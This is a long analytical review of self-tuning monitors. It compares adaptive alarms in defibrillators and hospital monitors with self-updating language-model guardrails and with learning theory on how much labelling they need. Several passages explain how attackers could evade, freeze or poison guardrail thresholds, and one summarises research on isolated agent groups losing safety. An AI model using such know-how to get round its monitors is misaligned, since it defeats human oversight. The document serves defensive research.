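Missed fibrillation can be fatal, and doctors can make it more likely when they try to prevent unnecessary shocks. They often program ICDs to wait for more fast beats before delivering a shock, but fibrillation's signals weaken over time and become harder for the device to detect. According to Lee and colleagues, nearly all the deaths from missed signals in an earlier postmortem study involved ICDs with these longer waiting periods.

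Abbott, another manufacturer, added a safeguard called VF Therapy Assurance. The device monitors the usual signal from the tip of the lead and a second signal between a coil in the heart and the device's case. Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals*, explain that the safeguard activates during a fast rhythm if the second signal is below 0.6 mV for two beats in a row or disappears for more than two seconds. The device then needs only six fast intervals to confirm fibrillation, treats a slower heart rate than usual as dangerous, and goes straight to a shock.

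The patient was an 82-year-old man whose normal beats measured at least 12 mV, so his doctors had no obvious reason to expect the device to miss signals. When his ICD tried to correct a fast rhythm with pacing, the rhythm turned into fibrillation. The device missed many of the signals and kept pacing. The second signal then disappeared for more than two seconds, which activated the safeguard, and a shock restored his rhythm.

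In this case, the second signal did not show the fibrillation clearly either. The safeguard worked because its designers treated a missing signal during a fast rhythm as a warning. Like search-back, it relies on knowledge of how hearts behave. A monitor could likewise become stricter if an agent's activity log suddenly went blank during a risky task.

*A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* (Matsumoto, Shimeno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 58-year-old woman whose ICD had once mistaken atrial fibrillation for ventricular fibrillation. To prevent unnecessary treatment, her doctors set the device to end an episode after three normal-looking intervals instead of five. When she later had real ventricular fibrillation, the first shock failed and the signals shrank. The device counted three apparently normal intervals and classified the episode as over. Two weak beats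 on the second signal then activated the VF Therapy Assurance safeguard, and another shock restored her rhythm.

Matsumoto and colleagues replayed the recording without the safeguard and found that the device would still have reached five normal-looking intervals and ended the episode, so the doctors' change, which made the device more lenient after a false alarm, may not be to blame. By the time of the second shock, the device would have counted only 6 of the 30 fast intervals it needed to detect fibrillation again. The doctors still went back to five intervals and made the device more sensitive by lowering its setting from 0.5 to 0.3 mV.

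These two reports show how a second signal can save a patient, but they don't show how often this happens. Doctors are more likely to publish a rescue than a case where the safeguard caused an unnecessary shock or failed to help. The two signals also share part of the same lead, so one broken wire could affect both.

### Trial data from 2025

A larger study, *Sensing and detection performance of the novel, small-diameter OmniaSecure defibrillation lead* (2025), gives better evidence of how often ICDs miss fibrillation. Sanders, Mason and colleagues followed 643 patients with a new Medtronic lead. During implantation, doctors caused fibrillation in 123 patients. The devices detected it in 120 of them at the least sensitive setting, 1.2 mV, and in the other three at more sensitive settings.

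If these devices used the cap that Lee and colleagues describe, the cap would have been 9.6 mV at that setting. The patients' normal beats averaged 10.2 mV, and 75% of that is 7.7 mV, which is below the cap, so a typical patient would not have been affected. An adaptive threshold can therefore work well without a cap in most people. The cap matters more when signals are unusually variable, or at more sensitive settings, where it is lower.

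During follow-up, the devices successfully detected and treated 670 episodes of dangerous fast rhythms in 94 patients, and doctors reported no missed episodes. This is only partly reassuring, because a device that misses an episode doesn't record it as one. Doctors would learn of it only if the patient became ill or another device captured it. The induced episodes don't have this problem, because the doctors knew that fibrillation was present.

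Sanders and colleagues also replayed 33 recorded episodes through a simulated device. Changing the sensitivity from 0.3 to 1.2 mV increased the average detection time from 7.1 to 7.8 seconds. Two episodes took more than 2.5 seconds longer to detect, a delay the researchers considered clinically significant. The replay included only episodes in which the original device had sensed at least 30 fast intervals, so it excluded any that the device had missed entirely.

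Doctors sometimes need the less sensitive settings because an ICD can count T waves as beats and deliver a painful, unnecessary shock. This happened to three patients in the trial, and reprogramming stopped it. The trial had no comparison group, and several of its researchers work for Medtronic, but the induced tests are strong evidence that most patients have some room for adjustment.

Inducing fibrillation to test an implant is the closest equivalent to planting an unsafe action to test a monitor, but it puts the patient at some risk. Lee and colleagues report that large trials found no benefit from testing every patient, so guidelines recommend against routine tests for the most common type of implant. They suggest testing patients whose normal heart signals are weak instead. Similarly, an operator with few outside labels could use most of them where the monitor's signals are weakest.

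### Learning a patient's normal range

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a vital sign, such as heart rate, goes above or below a limit. A limit that suits most patients may be wrong for an athlete with a slow pulse or someone recovering from surgery. Letting the monitor learn each patient's normal range seems reasonable, although the patient may already be ill while it learns.

Van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, using recordings from 39 surgical patients in Amsterdam. A chest sensor measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes, for 3,999 hours in total. The patients had 18 complications during that time, including pneumonia, wound infections and leaks from surgical joins.

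The original system sounded an alarm after seven abnormal readings in a row. Van Rossum and colleagues simulated other rules and counted a complication as detected early if a related alarm sounded in the 24 hours before its diagnosis. They based the personal limits on the 1st and 99th percentiles of each patient's readings during the first 24 hours.

| Alarm rule | Complications detected early | Alarms per patient per day | Share of alarms that were false |
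|---|---|---|---|
| Original fixed limits | 39% | 0.49 | 59% |
| Personal limits from the first 24 hours | 56% | 1.81 | 83% |
| Steep changes over four hours | 50% | 3.47 | 94% |
| Higher upper limits for four days after surgery | 33% | 0.42 | 45% |
| Longer delay before an alarm | 33% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Higher upper limits during the day | 33% | 0.35 | 66% |
| The previous three changes combined | 61% | 0.59 | 70% |

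Personal limits detected 10 complications early instead of 7, but set off almost four times as many alarms, which would be about 300 over the whole study instead of 83. Some of the extra detections may have been luck, because a system that sounds alarms more often is more likely to sound one by chance on the day before a diagnosis.

The combined rule seems much better, with 11 early detections from about 98 alarms, but the result is odd because all three changes make an alarm harder to trigger, and each reduced early detection when used alone. Any series of readings that triggered the combined rule would also have met the original rule's conditions.

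The timing of alarms may explain the extra detections. After an alarm, the original system needed five normal readings in a row before it could sound the same alarm again. A patient whose heart rate stayed high for days might set it off only once, too early to count as a detection within 24 hours. A higher limit could delay that alarm or split the long episode into several alarms, one of which fell within the 24 hours. The simulation may also have contained an error. Either way, the extra detections don't show that the combined rule detected danger that the original had missed.

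The sample was also so small that a single complication changes the detection rate by more than five percentage points. Van Rossum and colleagues chose the settings using the same patients on whom they reported the results. The combined rule needs a test on new patients before a hospital relies on it.

### When the baseline is already abnormal

Suppose a patient develops an infection soon after surgery, and their heart rate ranges from 105 to 130 beats per minute on the first day. A personal upper limit based on that range would be close to 130, compared with the original fixed limit of 120. The monitor would stay silent at 125, although that rate could be a sign of the infection. If treatment then lowered the rate to 85, the monitor would sound an alarm because 85 is unusually low compared with the patient's first-day range.

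Van Rossum and colleagues question whether a patient's normal limits should be based only on earlier readings taken after surgery. Readings from before the operation might be a better baseline, as long as staff allow for the normal effects of surgery.

Many bedside monitors have a simpler function that a nurse can select to set new limits around the patient's current readings. If the function sets limits 20% above and below the current value, a patient with a heart rate of 100 gets an upper limit of 120. If the rate slowly climbs to 118 and a nurse resets the limits, the new upper limit is about 142. Another reset at 140 would raise it to 168. The heart rate could rise by 40% without an alarm, even though each reset looked reasonable at the time.

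A maximum that the function can't exceed would limit this drift. Showing the nurse the original limits next to the proposed ones would also limit it, because the danger is much easier to see when someone compares 168 with 120 than with 142.

Koomen, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude*, agree that limits for critically ill patients need to change over time. But they point out that the safe range depends on the patient's diagnosis, current condition and other illnesses, and they want clinicians involved in the adjustments. A low blood pressure reading alone doesn't show whether there is an emergency, because low pressure may be a treatment goal for one patient and an emergency for another.

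### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals have a strong reason to automate alarm limits, because most alarms don't require action. Staff who hear too many of them respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem called alarm fatigue. Koomen and colleagues found that vital-sign monitors alone produced 100 to 120 alarms per nurse in each eight-hour shift at two Dutch hospitals, or about one every four minutes. They also cite a US hospital whose 77 intensive care beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms in a month, or roughly 1,100 per bed per day.

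Koomen and colleagues warn that widening the limits, the obvious solution, makes monitors less sensitive to real changes. They propose connecting all the devices around a bed so software can compare their signals and combine related alarms into one. This might reduce false alarms without raising every threshold, because a loose sensor usually affects one device while a serious illness often affects several. Their paper describes a design rather than a trial, so it doesn't show how large the benefit would be.

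Alarm fatigue can also corrupt the data an automatic system learns from. If nurses ignore an alarm because they have heard too many, the log shows an alarm with no response. A system that treated every ignored alarm as false would loosen its limits, even if some of those alarms had been real. Treatment can mislead the system too. When an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the alert looks like a mistake, as happened with the hospital prediction models.

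Mosch, Sümer and colleagues (2024), in *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*, show why staff reactions are poor labels. During 102 hours of observation in a German intensive care unit, nurses and doctors paused or ignored most alarms unless they were red, the most urgent kind. But staff also said that frequent alarms helped them notice when a patient was getting worse, so an alarm could be useful even if nobody visibly reacted to it. The same hospital is developing software that uses past alarms and staff reactions to predict which alarms need action, so how it treats alarms that got no visible reaction will affect how well it works.

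### Why staff still approve the limits

Doctors in the unit usually chose the limits and nurses entered them. Ideally, staff would have reviewed the limits every morning, but they often didn't have time. Instead, they tended to change the limits after a new diagnosis or test result, or when a monitor kept sounding unnecessary alarms. They sometimes agreed on a change at the bedside without updating the patient's record, which left the next shift with the wrong information.

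This manual process has its own bias, which could make limits more lenient over time even though a person approves every change. Somebody will probably change a limit that is too strict because it causes repeated alarms, but nobody has a reason to check one that is too lenient when no alarms sound.

Mosch and colleagues asked staff about a system that would suggest alarm limits for each patient. Several nurses doubted that software could account for such different patients, and they wanted to know what a suggestion was based on. Doctors welcomed the prospect of fewer alarms, but one said that judging whether a limit was suitable would still be a doctor's job. The interviews took place before the hospital had tested the system, so staff could only say what they expected of it.

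Human approval is most useful when the person has information the software lacks, such as a change in the treatment plan. It is less useful if busy staff accept suggestions automatically, as most Claude Code users do with permission prompts. Staff in the German unit thought suggestions would help most with patients they didn't yet know, and when a limit was overdue for review. A system could therefore prompt staff to review limits every morning, even if no alarm had sounded, and show the patient's recent readings and the reason for any proposed change.

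## Language-model guardrails that update themselves

Guardrails are monitors that check a language model's inputs and outputs. A guardrail that updates itself has to find its mistakes, propose a change and apply it. Current systems differ mainly in who or what decides that a mistake has happened, and in whether anyone tests a change before it takes effect.

### When Meta-Guard may move its thresholds

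Meta-Guard is part of Director-AI, a software library from Anulum. It records a guardrail's decisions and can move two thresholds, one for warnings and a higher one for stopping an output. The documentation explains the design but gives no evidence that Meta-Guard makes a guardrail safer.

Meta-Guard checks the most recent decisions (256 by default) for drift using three alarms. The first, the Page-Hinkley test, adds up how far the scores depart from their expected average. The second tracks how often the guardrail takes each action. The third uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the risk score and the true label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). Only the Brier score needs outside labels, so the other two alarms can't distinguish an attack from a harmless change in traffic.

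An optional production policy can leave the thresholds unchanged even when an alarm sounds. It requires at least 20% of the decisions, or 52 out of 256, to be labelled, which limits tuning on verdicts that nobody has checked. It also blocks a change if more than half of the decisions come from one customer, whose traffic could otherwise set the thresholds for everyone. The policy does the same if one prompt makes up more than 40% of the decisions, since an attacker could try to move the thresholds by sending the same message repeatedly.

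These checks have gaps. An attacker could spread requests over several accounts, or reword each prompt slightly so that it no longer counts as a repeat. The labelling check counts labels regardless of which decisions they cover, so 52 labels on blocked cases would satisfy it but provide no information about false approvals. An attacker who benefits from the current thresholds could freeze them by flooding the window. If an operator leaves the policy off, Meta-Guard can change its thresholds without any labels.

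Other parts of Director-AI depend more on labels. Anulum's *Adaptive Threshold Learning* describes a tool that compares thresholds on human-labelled cases and only makes recommendations. Anulum's *Runtime threshold governor* describes a tool that changes the threshold in small steps and needs human approval unless the operator turns that requirement off. In the governor's benchmark, a threshold took eight steps of 0.05 to move from 0.5 to 0.9. The result confirms that the software obeys its step limit, but not that 0.9 was a good threshold.

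Anulum's *Self-Healing Threshold Controller* sets aside about a third of the labelled cases for testing and accepts a new threshold only if it lowers the weighted error count on them. The documentation's example counts a missed error three times as much as a false alarm. The controller can later restore the old threshold if the new one does worse on fresh labels. These safeguards are sensible, but the example settings allow a change after only 20 labelled cases. About seven of those would be in the test set, so a single case could decide whether the new threshold is accepted.

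### SESG's path from a missed threat to a new version

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has used a more ambitious system since April 2026 to update its commercial guardrail, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails). It responds to new jailbreak techniques and to kinds of harmful content that the guardrail has not learned to recognize.

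Sangfor's security team finds new jailbreaks through customers, internal tests, research papers and forums. Customers also report new kinds of harmful content, and SESG searches live traffic for more. It represents the meaning of each conversation as a list of numbers, then calculates the conversation's average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It flags the conversation if this distance exceeds the same measure for 99% of the training examples. When at least 30 flagged conversations form a group, the team decides whether they represent a new harm, a harmless change or noise.

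SESG recalculates this novelty threshold whenever the training set grows. This is safer than the percentile ratchet because the threshold comes from selected training examples rather than from whatever the guardrail recently approved. But once a topic is in the training set, similar conversations no longer count as new, even if the guardrail still misclassifies them. SESG may therefore never flag a new attack on a familiar topic as new.

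After confirming a threat, the team supplies at least 30 examples and a written description of what counts as harmful. For gambling, the description treats coaching someone to bet as harmful but not discouraging them from gambling. Several language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak, the models rewrite requests that people have already labelled and keep the original labels. Another component checks the examples against the team's description and sends faulty ones back.

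SESG then uses the deployed guardrail to help choose training data for the next version. It runs the guardrail eight times on each example and counts the example as hard if any run is wrong or the average confidence is 80% or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples, along with some easy ones to keep the new version from becoming too biased in one direction. In the role-play round, the published totals imply about 1,100 hard harmless examples and 570 hard harmful ones, to which SESG added about 280 easy examples of each kind.

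Ming and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of which model they train in each round. In their overview, they start from the deployed guardrail, but in their detailed description, they start again from the original base model every round and train it on all the examples collected so far. If the detailed description is right, the old guardrail influences the new one only by selecting data, so errors in its weights don't carry over directly, although bad examples could stay in the training set.

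SESG deploys a new version if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new data. Otherwise, it adds a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for correct labels. People take over after two failed attempts.

### SESG's results

Over six rounds, SESG's scores on the six new threats rose from 22–84 to 96–99. To be deployed, each version had to score at least 95 on its own threat, which partly explains the high scores. On three sets of attacks recreated from published research, which are a better test, scores rose from 75 to 94, from 82 to 97 and from 71 to 92. Qwen3Guard-8B, a larger guardrail without such updates, scored 61, 97 and 91, so SESG had a large advantage on only one set.

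The updates did not harm the guardrail's general performance. Between the first and last versions, scores rose on five of six public safety benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the other. A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

Ming and colleagues also tested different ways of selecting the training examples:

| Training examples kept | F1, gambling | F1, role-play |
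|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Hard examples only | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| More easy examples on the side the guardrail handled badly | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| More easy examples on the side it handled well (SESG) | 98.6 | 98.4 |

SESG's selection was about as accurate as using all the examples, so its main benefit is a smaller training set. The F1 score of 89.4 for role-play appears to be a copying error, because it is identical to the recall in the same row and the other figures imply a score of about 93.6. Removing the easy examples probably lowered the score by about 5 points in that round, rather than 9. In the two rounds that used reinforcement learning, removing them raised the score on the new threat by 4 and 5 points.

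From April to June 2026, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. The exception was an attack in a language for which its models generated poor training data. The 15 threats include only those that somebody had found and confirmed, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks the guardrail was still missing.

People spend only about two hours on each round, but they supply most of the ground truth. They decide whether the guardrail has made a mistake and what counts as harmful, and every later step builds on those decisions. Ming and colleagues deliberately kept this human confirmation step because it makes the system harder to poison with false examples. They did not compare SESG with a version without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

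SESG also looks for missed threats rather than harmless requests that the guardrail wrongly blocks, though it can still correct false blocks that involve a new threat. Before any updates, the guardrail caught 97% of role-play attacks but also blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests. Training on the selected data brought that false block rate below 2%.

Some other designs put more checks between finding a problem and changing the guardrail. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system where new attacks or errors can start an investigation but never change the live policy automatically. A stronger model judges unlabelled cases without seeing the guardrail's verdicts. An independent review then covers the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, so it may catch mistakes that both models make. The component that proposes a change can't edit the labels or approve its own proposal. In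 *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use independent audits for the protective tools that their system creates and refines.

### Learning from users' corrections

Users can also provide outside labels by reporting mistakes. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the guardrail model unchanged and adds written rules to its prompt. At the end of each day, another language model turns the reported mistakes into general rules, such as one allowing people in confidential roles to share public information. Where similar cases have different correct answers, LiSA also writes narrower rules.

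A general rule takes effect only after enough evidence supports it. If s reports support a rule and c contradict it, LiSA calculates

confidence = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution represents the plausible values of the rule's true accuracy. With no contradictions, the formula simplifies to 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), where s is the number of supporting reports. Four supporting reports give a confidence of 0.549, just below the default cutoff of 0.55, while five give 0.607. With one contradiction, a rule needs about seven supporting reports to reach the cutoff.

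Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three benchmarks about privacy and harmful agent behavior. They also reversed the labels on some reports to imitate mistaken users. The table shows the average F1 score on separate test cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules only, no evidence requirement | 0.936 | 0.857 |
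| LiSA without the evidence requirement | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The evidence requirement made little difference when every report was correct, but it prevented most of the damage from incorrect reports, which makes it useful for any monitor that learns from labels that may be wrong.

The simulation gave the system an important advantage by providing a report on every case it got wrong. Real users will miss many mistakes, and they are more likely to notice a blocked request than a false approval. The incorrect reports in the simulation were also independent of each other, whereas attackers could coordinate theirs.

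The evidence requirement may also be weaker than it looks. According to the implementation details, a new rule starts with credit for every report from the same day that has a matching label, even reports about other subjects. Five reports of wrongly approved actions on five different subjects could therefore activate a new blocking rule immediately, if there were no reports of wrong blocks that day. The narrower rules have no minimum evidence requirement.

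### Writing new rules while the system runs

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) uses another model's judgment instead of users' reports. GPT-4o checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks those it classifies as harmful. After a block, GPT-4 Turbo writes a rule to stop similar requests earlier, matching them by word pattern or by meaning. The rule takes effect without human approval, but people can review it and turn it off.

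In each of five trials, Slater sent 520 harmful requests to a model with no safety training. On average, 0.27% succeeded and the system wrote 240 rules. Most of the protection came from GPT-4o, and Slater acknowledges that few attacks would have succeeded even without the rules. The main benefit of the rules is speed, because checking them takes about 15 milliseconds, while GPT-4o takes about a second.

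The rules generalized to some extent. In a separate test, Slater froze the rules written during the first 260 requests, and they stopped 68.5% of the other 260. All the requests came from one benchmark of direct harmful instructions, so more disguised attacks could be much harder to stop. Slater also used GPT-4o to measure safety, so the results may miss harmful answers that it failed to recognize. Abdulkadir's study had a similar problem because one classifier both filtered and graded.

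This design can block more and more requests over time, because it adds a rule after each harmful answer it detects but never removes one automatically. One published rule blocks requests in which a word such as "crack" comes shortly before "passwords", so it would also block someone asking how to protect a company from people who crack passwords. Blocked requests never reach GPT-4o, so the system can't detect this mistake by itself.

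The results are consistent with that concern. In tests with different underlying models, sets of 46, 62 and 223 rules blocked 1, 5 and 6 of 260 harmless requests, respectively, and the sets averaging 240 rules blocked about 11. Slater also warns that attackers could provoke rules that are too broad, but did not test this.

### Ten months of a detector's own labels

The closest long-term test of learning from verdicts alone is *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which trained a jailbreak detector on one month of human-labelled prompts from 2023. Each week after that, the detector labelled the new prompts and was retrained as if its labels were correct. Over the full ten-month dataset, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks with a false block rate of 0.1%, the same as a detector retrained on human labels. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

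The method was less reliable under other conditions. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false block rate of 1%.

| Training | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly updates | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly updates | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, updates every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
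| One month of initial labels, weekly updates to the final layer only | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the last three rows, retraining on the detector's own labels did slightly worse than not retraining. Those rows come from single runs, so the small declines could be due to chance. The larger gaps between its own labels and human labels are stronger evidence that the method needs a good starting point.

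The dataset also made the task easier than it might be in practice. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreak prompts reused 76 templates with different harmful requests, and the attackers did not adapt to the detector. One prompt in six was a jailbreak, which gave the detector far more unsafe examples than most monitors would see. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes improve its scores by learning from its own verdicts. It doesn't test whether a monitor can choose its own threshold, because Piet and colleagues used true labels to find the threshold for each false block rate.

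On two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were missing from its training data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. Piet and colleagues caught 51% and 79% with a separate test, which combines a suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and checks whether a model answers them. This test provides information independent of the detector's verdicts because it measures what the jailbreak does.

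The table shows which steps each system automates and what information comes from outside.

| System | What identifies a mistake | How changes take effect | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Guard (Anulum) | Drift alarms | Automatically, subject to optional checks | Labels on at least 20% of decisions if the policy is on |
| SESG (Ming and colleagues) | People, with help from a novelty search | Automatically after tests | Confirmed threats, examples and labelled tests |
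| LiSA (Kim and colleagues) | Users | Automatically each day | Users' corrections |
| Runtime rules (Slater) | GPT-4o | Automatically after each detected failure | A separate model's judgments and optional human review |
| Weekly retraining (Piet and colleagues) | Nothing after the first month | Automatically each week | Human labels from the first month |

### Must a closed group of agents become unsafe?

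Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim about learning without outside feedback. They argue that a group of AI agents can't keep improving itself while remaining both isolated and safe. If this held in general, it would be a serious objection to monitors that learn only from their own verdicts.

The argument represents human safety standards as an ideal distribution of outputs, in which safe outputs have nearly all the probability. In an isolated group, each new version of the agents depends only on the previous version. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that the agents can't gain information about those standards.

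The agents might lose safe behavior because they train on a limited sample of their own outputs, which may leave out safe behavior that is rare but important. If an agent refuses a certain dangerous request in one of every 1,000 outputs, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no such refusal. Wang and colleagues assume that behavior missing from the sample, along with anything similar, becomes less likely after training. Repeated rounds of training could then gradually eliminate it.

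This is a plausible way for safety to decline, but the argument doesn't prove that decline is inevitable. The inequality means that information can't increase, but it can stay the same. The rest of the argument applies only if some safe behavior becomes rare enough and the assumption about training holds. Two of the paper's proposed remedies, fixed safety rules and a return to an earlier version, don't require new information from people, so if they work, even an isolated group can limit the damage.

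The proof also doesn't apply directly to a monitor that receives new cases from outside. Piet and colleagues' detector learned from such cases, even though they came without ground truth.

The evidence for the claim is limited. Wang and colleagues describe conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including one in which agents embraced an invented religion called Crustafarianism. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such behavior is or whether it became more common. Moltbook may not have been isolated, since Wang and colleagues attribute one conversation to a user who urged AIs to go on strike. In another example, agents responded to a leaked password-like key by advising its owner to replace it, which is good security advice.

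Wang and colleagues also put agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, through 20 rounds of self-improvement. With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of the agents' answers to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. A version that stored its experience in memory lost safety more slowly but truthfulness faster. The experiment had no comparison group that received outside feedback, so it can't separate the effect of isolation from that of repeated updates. Earlier research they cite found that further training can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it.

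### What happens after an update

Most safety tests stop too early to show what repeated updates do. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) cover 683 papers on agents that change their own memory, tools or models. They found plenty of work on keeping harmful information out and blocking its immediate effects, but little evidence on repairing everything a bad update had influenced, or on whether a system stayed safe when it started adapting again.

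Their survey treats guardrail updates as part of this problem because a new guardrail changes what an agent can do and therefore what it learns next. Restoring an old threshold may not undo those effects. For instance, if SESG deployed a version trained on wrongly labelled examples, Sangfor would need to restore the old model, remove those examples from the training set and recalculate the novelty threshold. Otherwise, the next round could bring the mistake back.

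There appears to be no controlled long-term study of a deployed monitor that tunes itself from its verdicts alone. The strongest evidence from real use is for SESG, but it covers a few months, and SESG relies on people to confirm threats. Piet and colleagues studied a longer period, but they replayed old prompts, so the detector's verdicts could not change what users sent next. A direct test would run a self-tuning monitor and a frozen copy on separate, randomly assigned groups of users for many months. People would label a random sample of the actions each monitor approved and blocked.

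## How much outside checking a self-tuning monitor needs

Both testing a self-tuning monitor and tuning it reliably require outside labels. Learning theorists have worked out how fast a learner's errors grow with different amounts of feedback, using a model called partial monitoring. In this model, the learner makes one decision per case and incurs a loss if the decision is wrong, but may not find out what the loss was.

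Theorists measure the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For a monitor, the fixed choices are thresholds. If each error adds 1 to the loss, a regret of 50 means the monitor made 50 more errors than the best fixed threshold would have.

### From easy to hopeless

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) sorted nearly all problems with two possible outcomes, such as safe and unsafe, into four classes by how fast the best possible learner's regret grows in the worst case. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification for any finite number of outcomes.

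| Class | Growth of regret over n cases | Regret over a million cases, ignoring constants | Example for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | 0 | Checking every case costs nothing |
| Easy | √n | 1,000 | Every approved action reveals whether it was safe |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | 10,000 | The monitor can request labels, but each costs as much as an error |
| Hopeless | n | 1,000,000 | The monitor sees only its own verdicts |

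An example shows why the verdict-only monitor is in the hopeless class. Suppose 1,000 actions all score 0.65, and the outer loop can set the threshold at 0.6, which blocks them, or at 0.7, which approves them. The actions are either all safe or all unsafe, but the log is the same in both cases, so the outer loop behaves the same way. If it blocks 300 of the actions, it makes 300 errors if they are safe and 700 if they are unsafe. Whatever number it blocks, it makes at least 500 errors in one of the two cases, while the better fixed threshold makes none, and this minimum grows with the number of actions.

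This is a worst-case result, so some verdict-only systems can still do well, as Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector did.

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the classes by how much loss a learner must accept to get information, which is little in easy problems and a lot in hard ones. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a spam filter that can answer "don't know", with a loss of c, and then see the correct label. A wrong answer has a loss of 1. If c is at most 1/2, the problem is easy, because asking has no more expected loss than guessing when spam and legitimate email are equally likely. If c is higher, asking always has a higher expected loss than the better guess, and the problem is hard.

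The same reasoning works when one error is worse than the other. Suppose a false block has a loss of 1 and a false approval has a loss of 9. If an action has a 10% chance of being unsafe, approving it and blocking it both have an average loss of 0.9. The problem is therefore easy if a human review has a loss below 0.9. An operator who considers false approvals very harmful can accept a higher loss per review.

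### Learning thresholds from random queries

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) turned this theory into an algorithm that tunes a threshold during use. In each round, the system either makes a decision or requests the true label. It gets no feedback on whether its decisions were right.

The algorithm takes the probability a classifier gives each possible label and outputs the set of labels whose probabilities are within m of the highest, where m is the threshold being tuned. Suppose a classifier gives a prompt a 50% chance of being a privacy risk, 35% of being safe and 12% of being misinformation, with 3% spread over other risks. With m = 0, the set contains only "privacy risk". With m = 0.2 it also contains "safe", with m = 0.4 it adds "misinformation", and with m = 1 it contains every label.

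A larger set is more likely to contain the true label but is less useful. The algorithm therefore rewards each threshold as follows:

reward = 1 − m × (1 − β) if the set contains the true label, and 0 otherwise

The operator chooses β, and a higher β favors larger sets. If β is 0.75 and the prompt in the example is safe, the reward is 0 at m = 0, 0.95 at m = 0.2, 0.90 at m = 0.4 and 0.75 at m = 1. One label is enough to calculate the reward of every threshold, including those the system didn't use.

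The algorithm keeps a running score for each threshold and repeats these steps:

1. With probability ε, it asks for the true label and makes no decision. It calculates every threshold's reward R and adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε to that threshold's score.
2. Otherwise, it picks a threshold at random, strongly favoring those with high scores, and uses it to output a set. It adds 1 to every threshold's score.

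Adding 1 without any evidence looks odd, but the queries correct for it. Suppose ε is 5%. If a threshold's set misses the true label, its reward is 0. It gains 1 in the 95% of rounds without a query and loses 19 in the 5% with one, so its average gain is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0. A threshold with a reward of 0.95 gains 1 without a query and nothing with one, for an average of 0.95. In general, the average is

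(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (1 − (1 − R)/ε) = R

Each threshold's expected score therefore equals its true total reward, provided the queries are random, with the same known probability for every case. Labels on blocked actions alone would not be enough.

### What the guarantee is worth

Skalse and colleagues recommend asking for labels in a share T^(−1/3) of rounds, where T is the total number of cases. Coverage is the share of rounds in which the system outputs a set that contains the true label, so a query counts as a failure. On average, coverage is at least

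β − (2√(ln k) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where k is the number of thresholds the algorithm chooses from. The table shows the results with six thresholds.

| Cases | Share labelled | Expected labels | Coverage below β by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 37 points |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 464 | 17 points |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 2,154 | 8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 4 points |

The share of cases that need labels falls as traffic grows, but the number of labels keeps rising. All these shares are well below the 20% that Meta-Guard's optional policy requires.

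No algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because the problem is in the hard class. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) proves a lower bound for a closely related problem, and that bound also implies that average regret shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of labels. Halving average regret therefore takes about four times as many labels.

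The same algorithm could tune a monitor's blocking threshold, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an error. The bound on regret still holds, but it is weak when unsafe actions are rare. Over a million cases with six thresholds, it allows the monitor an error rate almost 4 percentage points higher than that of the best fixed threshold. If only 0.5% of actions are unsafe, a monitor that approved everything would have an error rate of 0.5%, well within the bound. The bound would rule out that monitor only after about 400 million cases, with some 540,000 labels.

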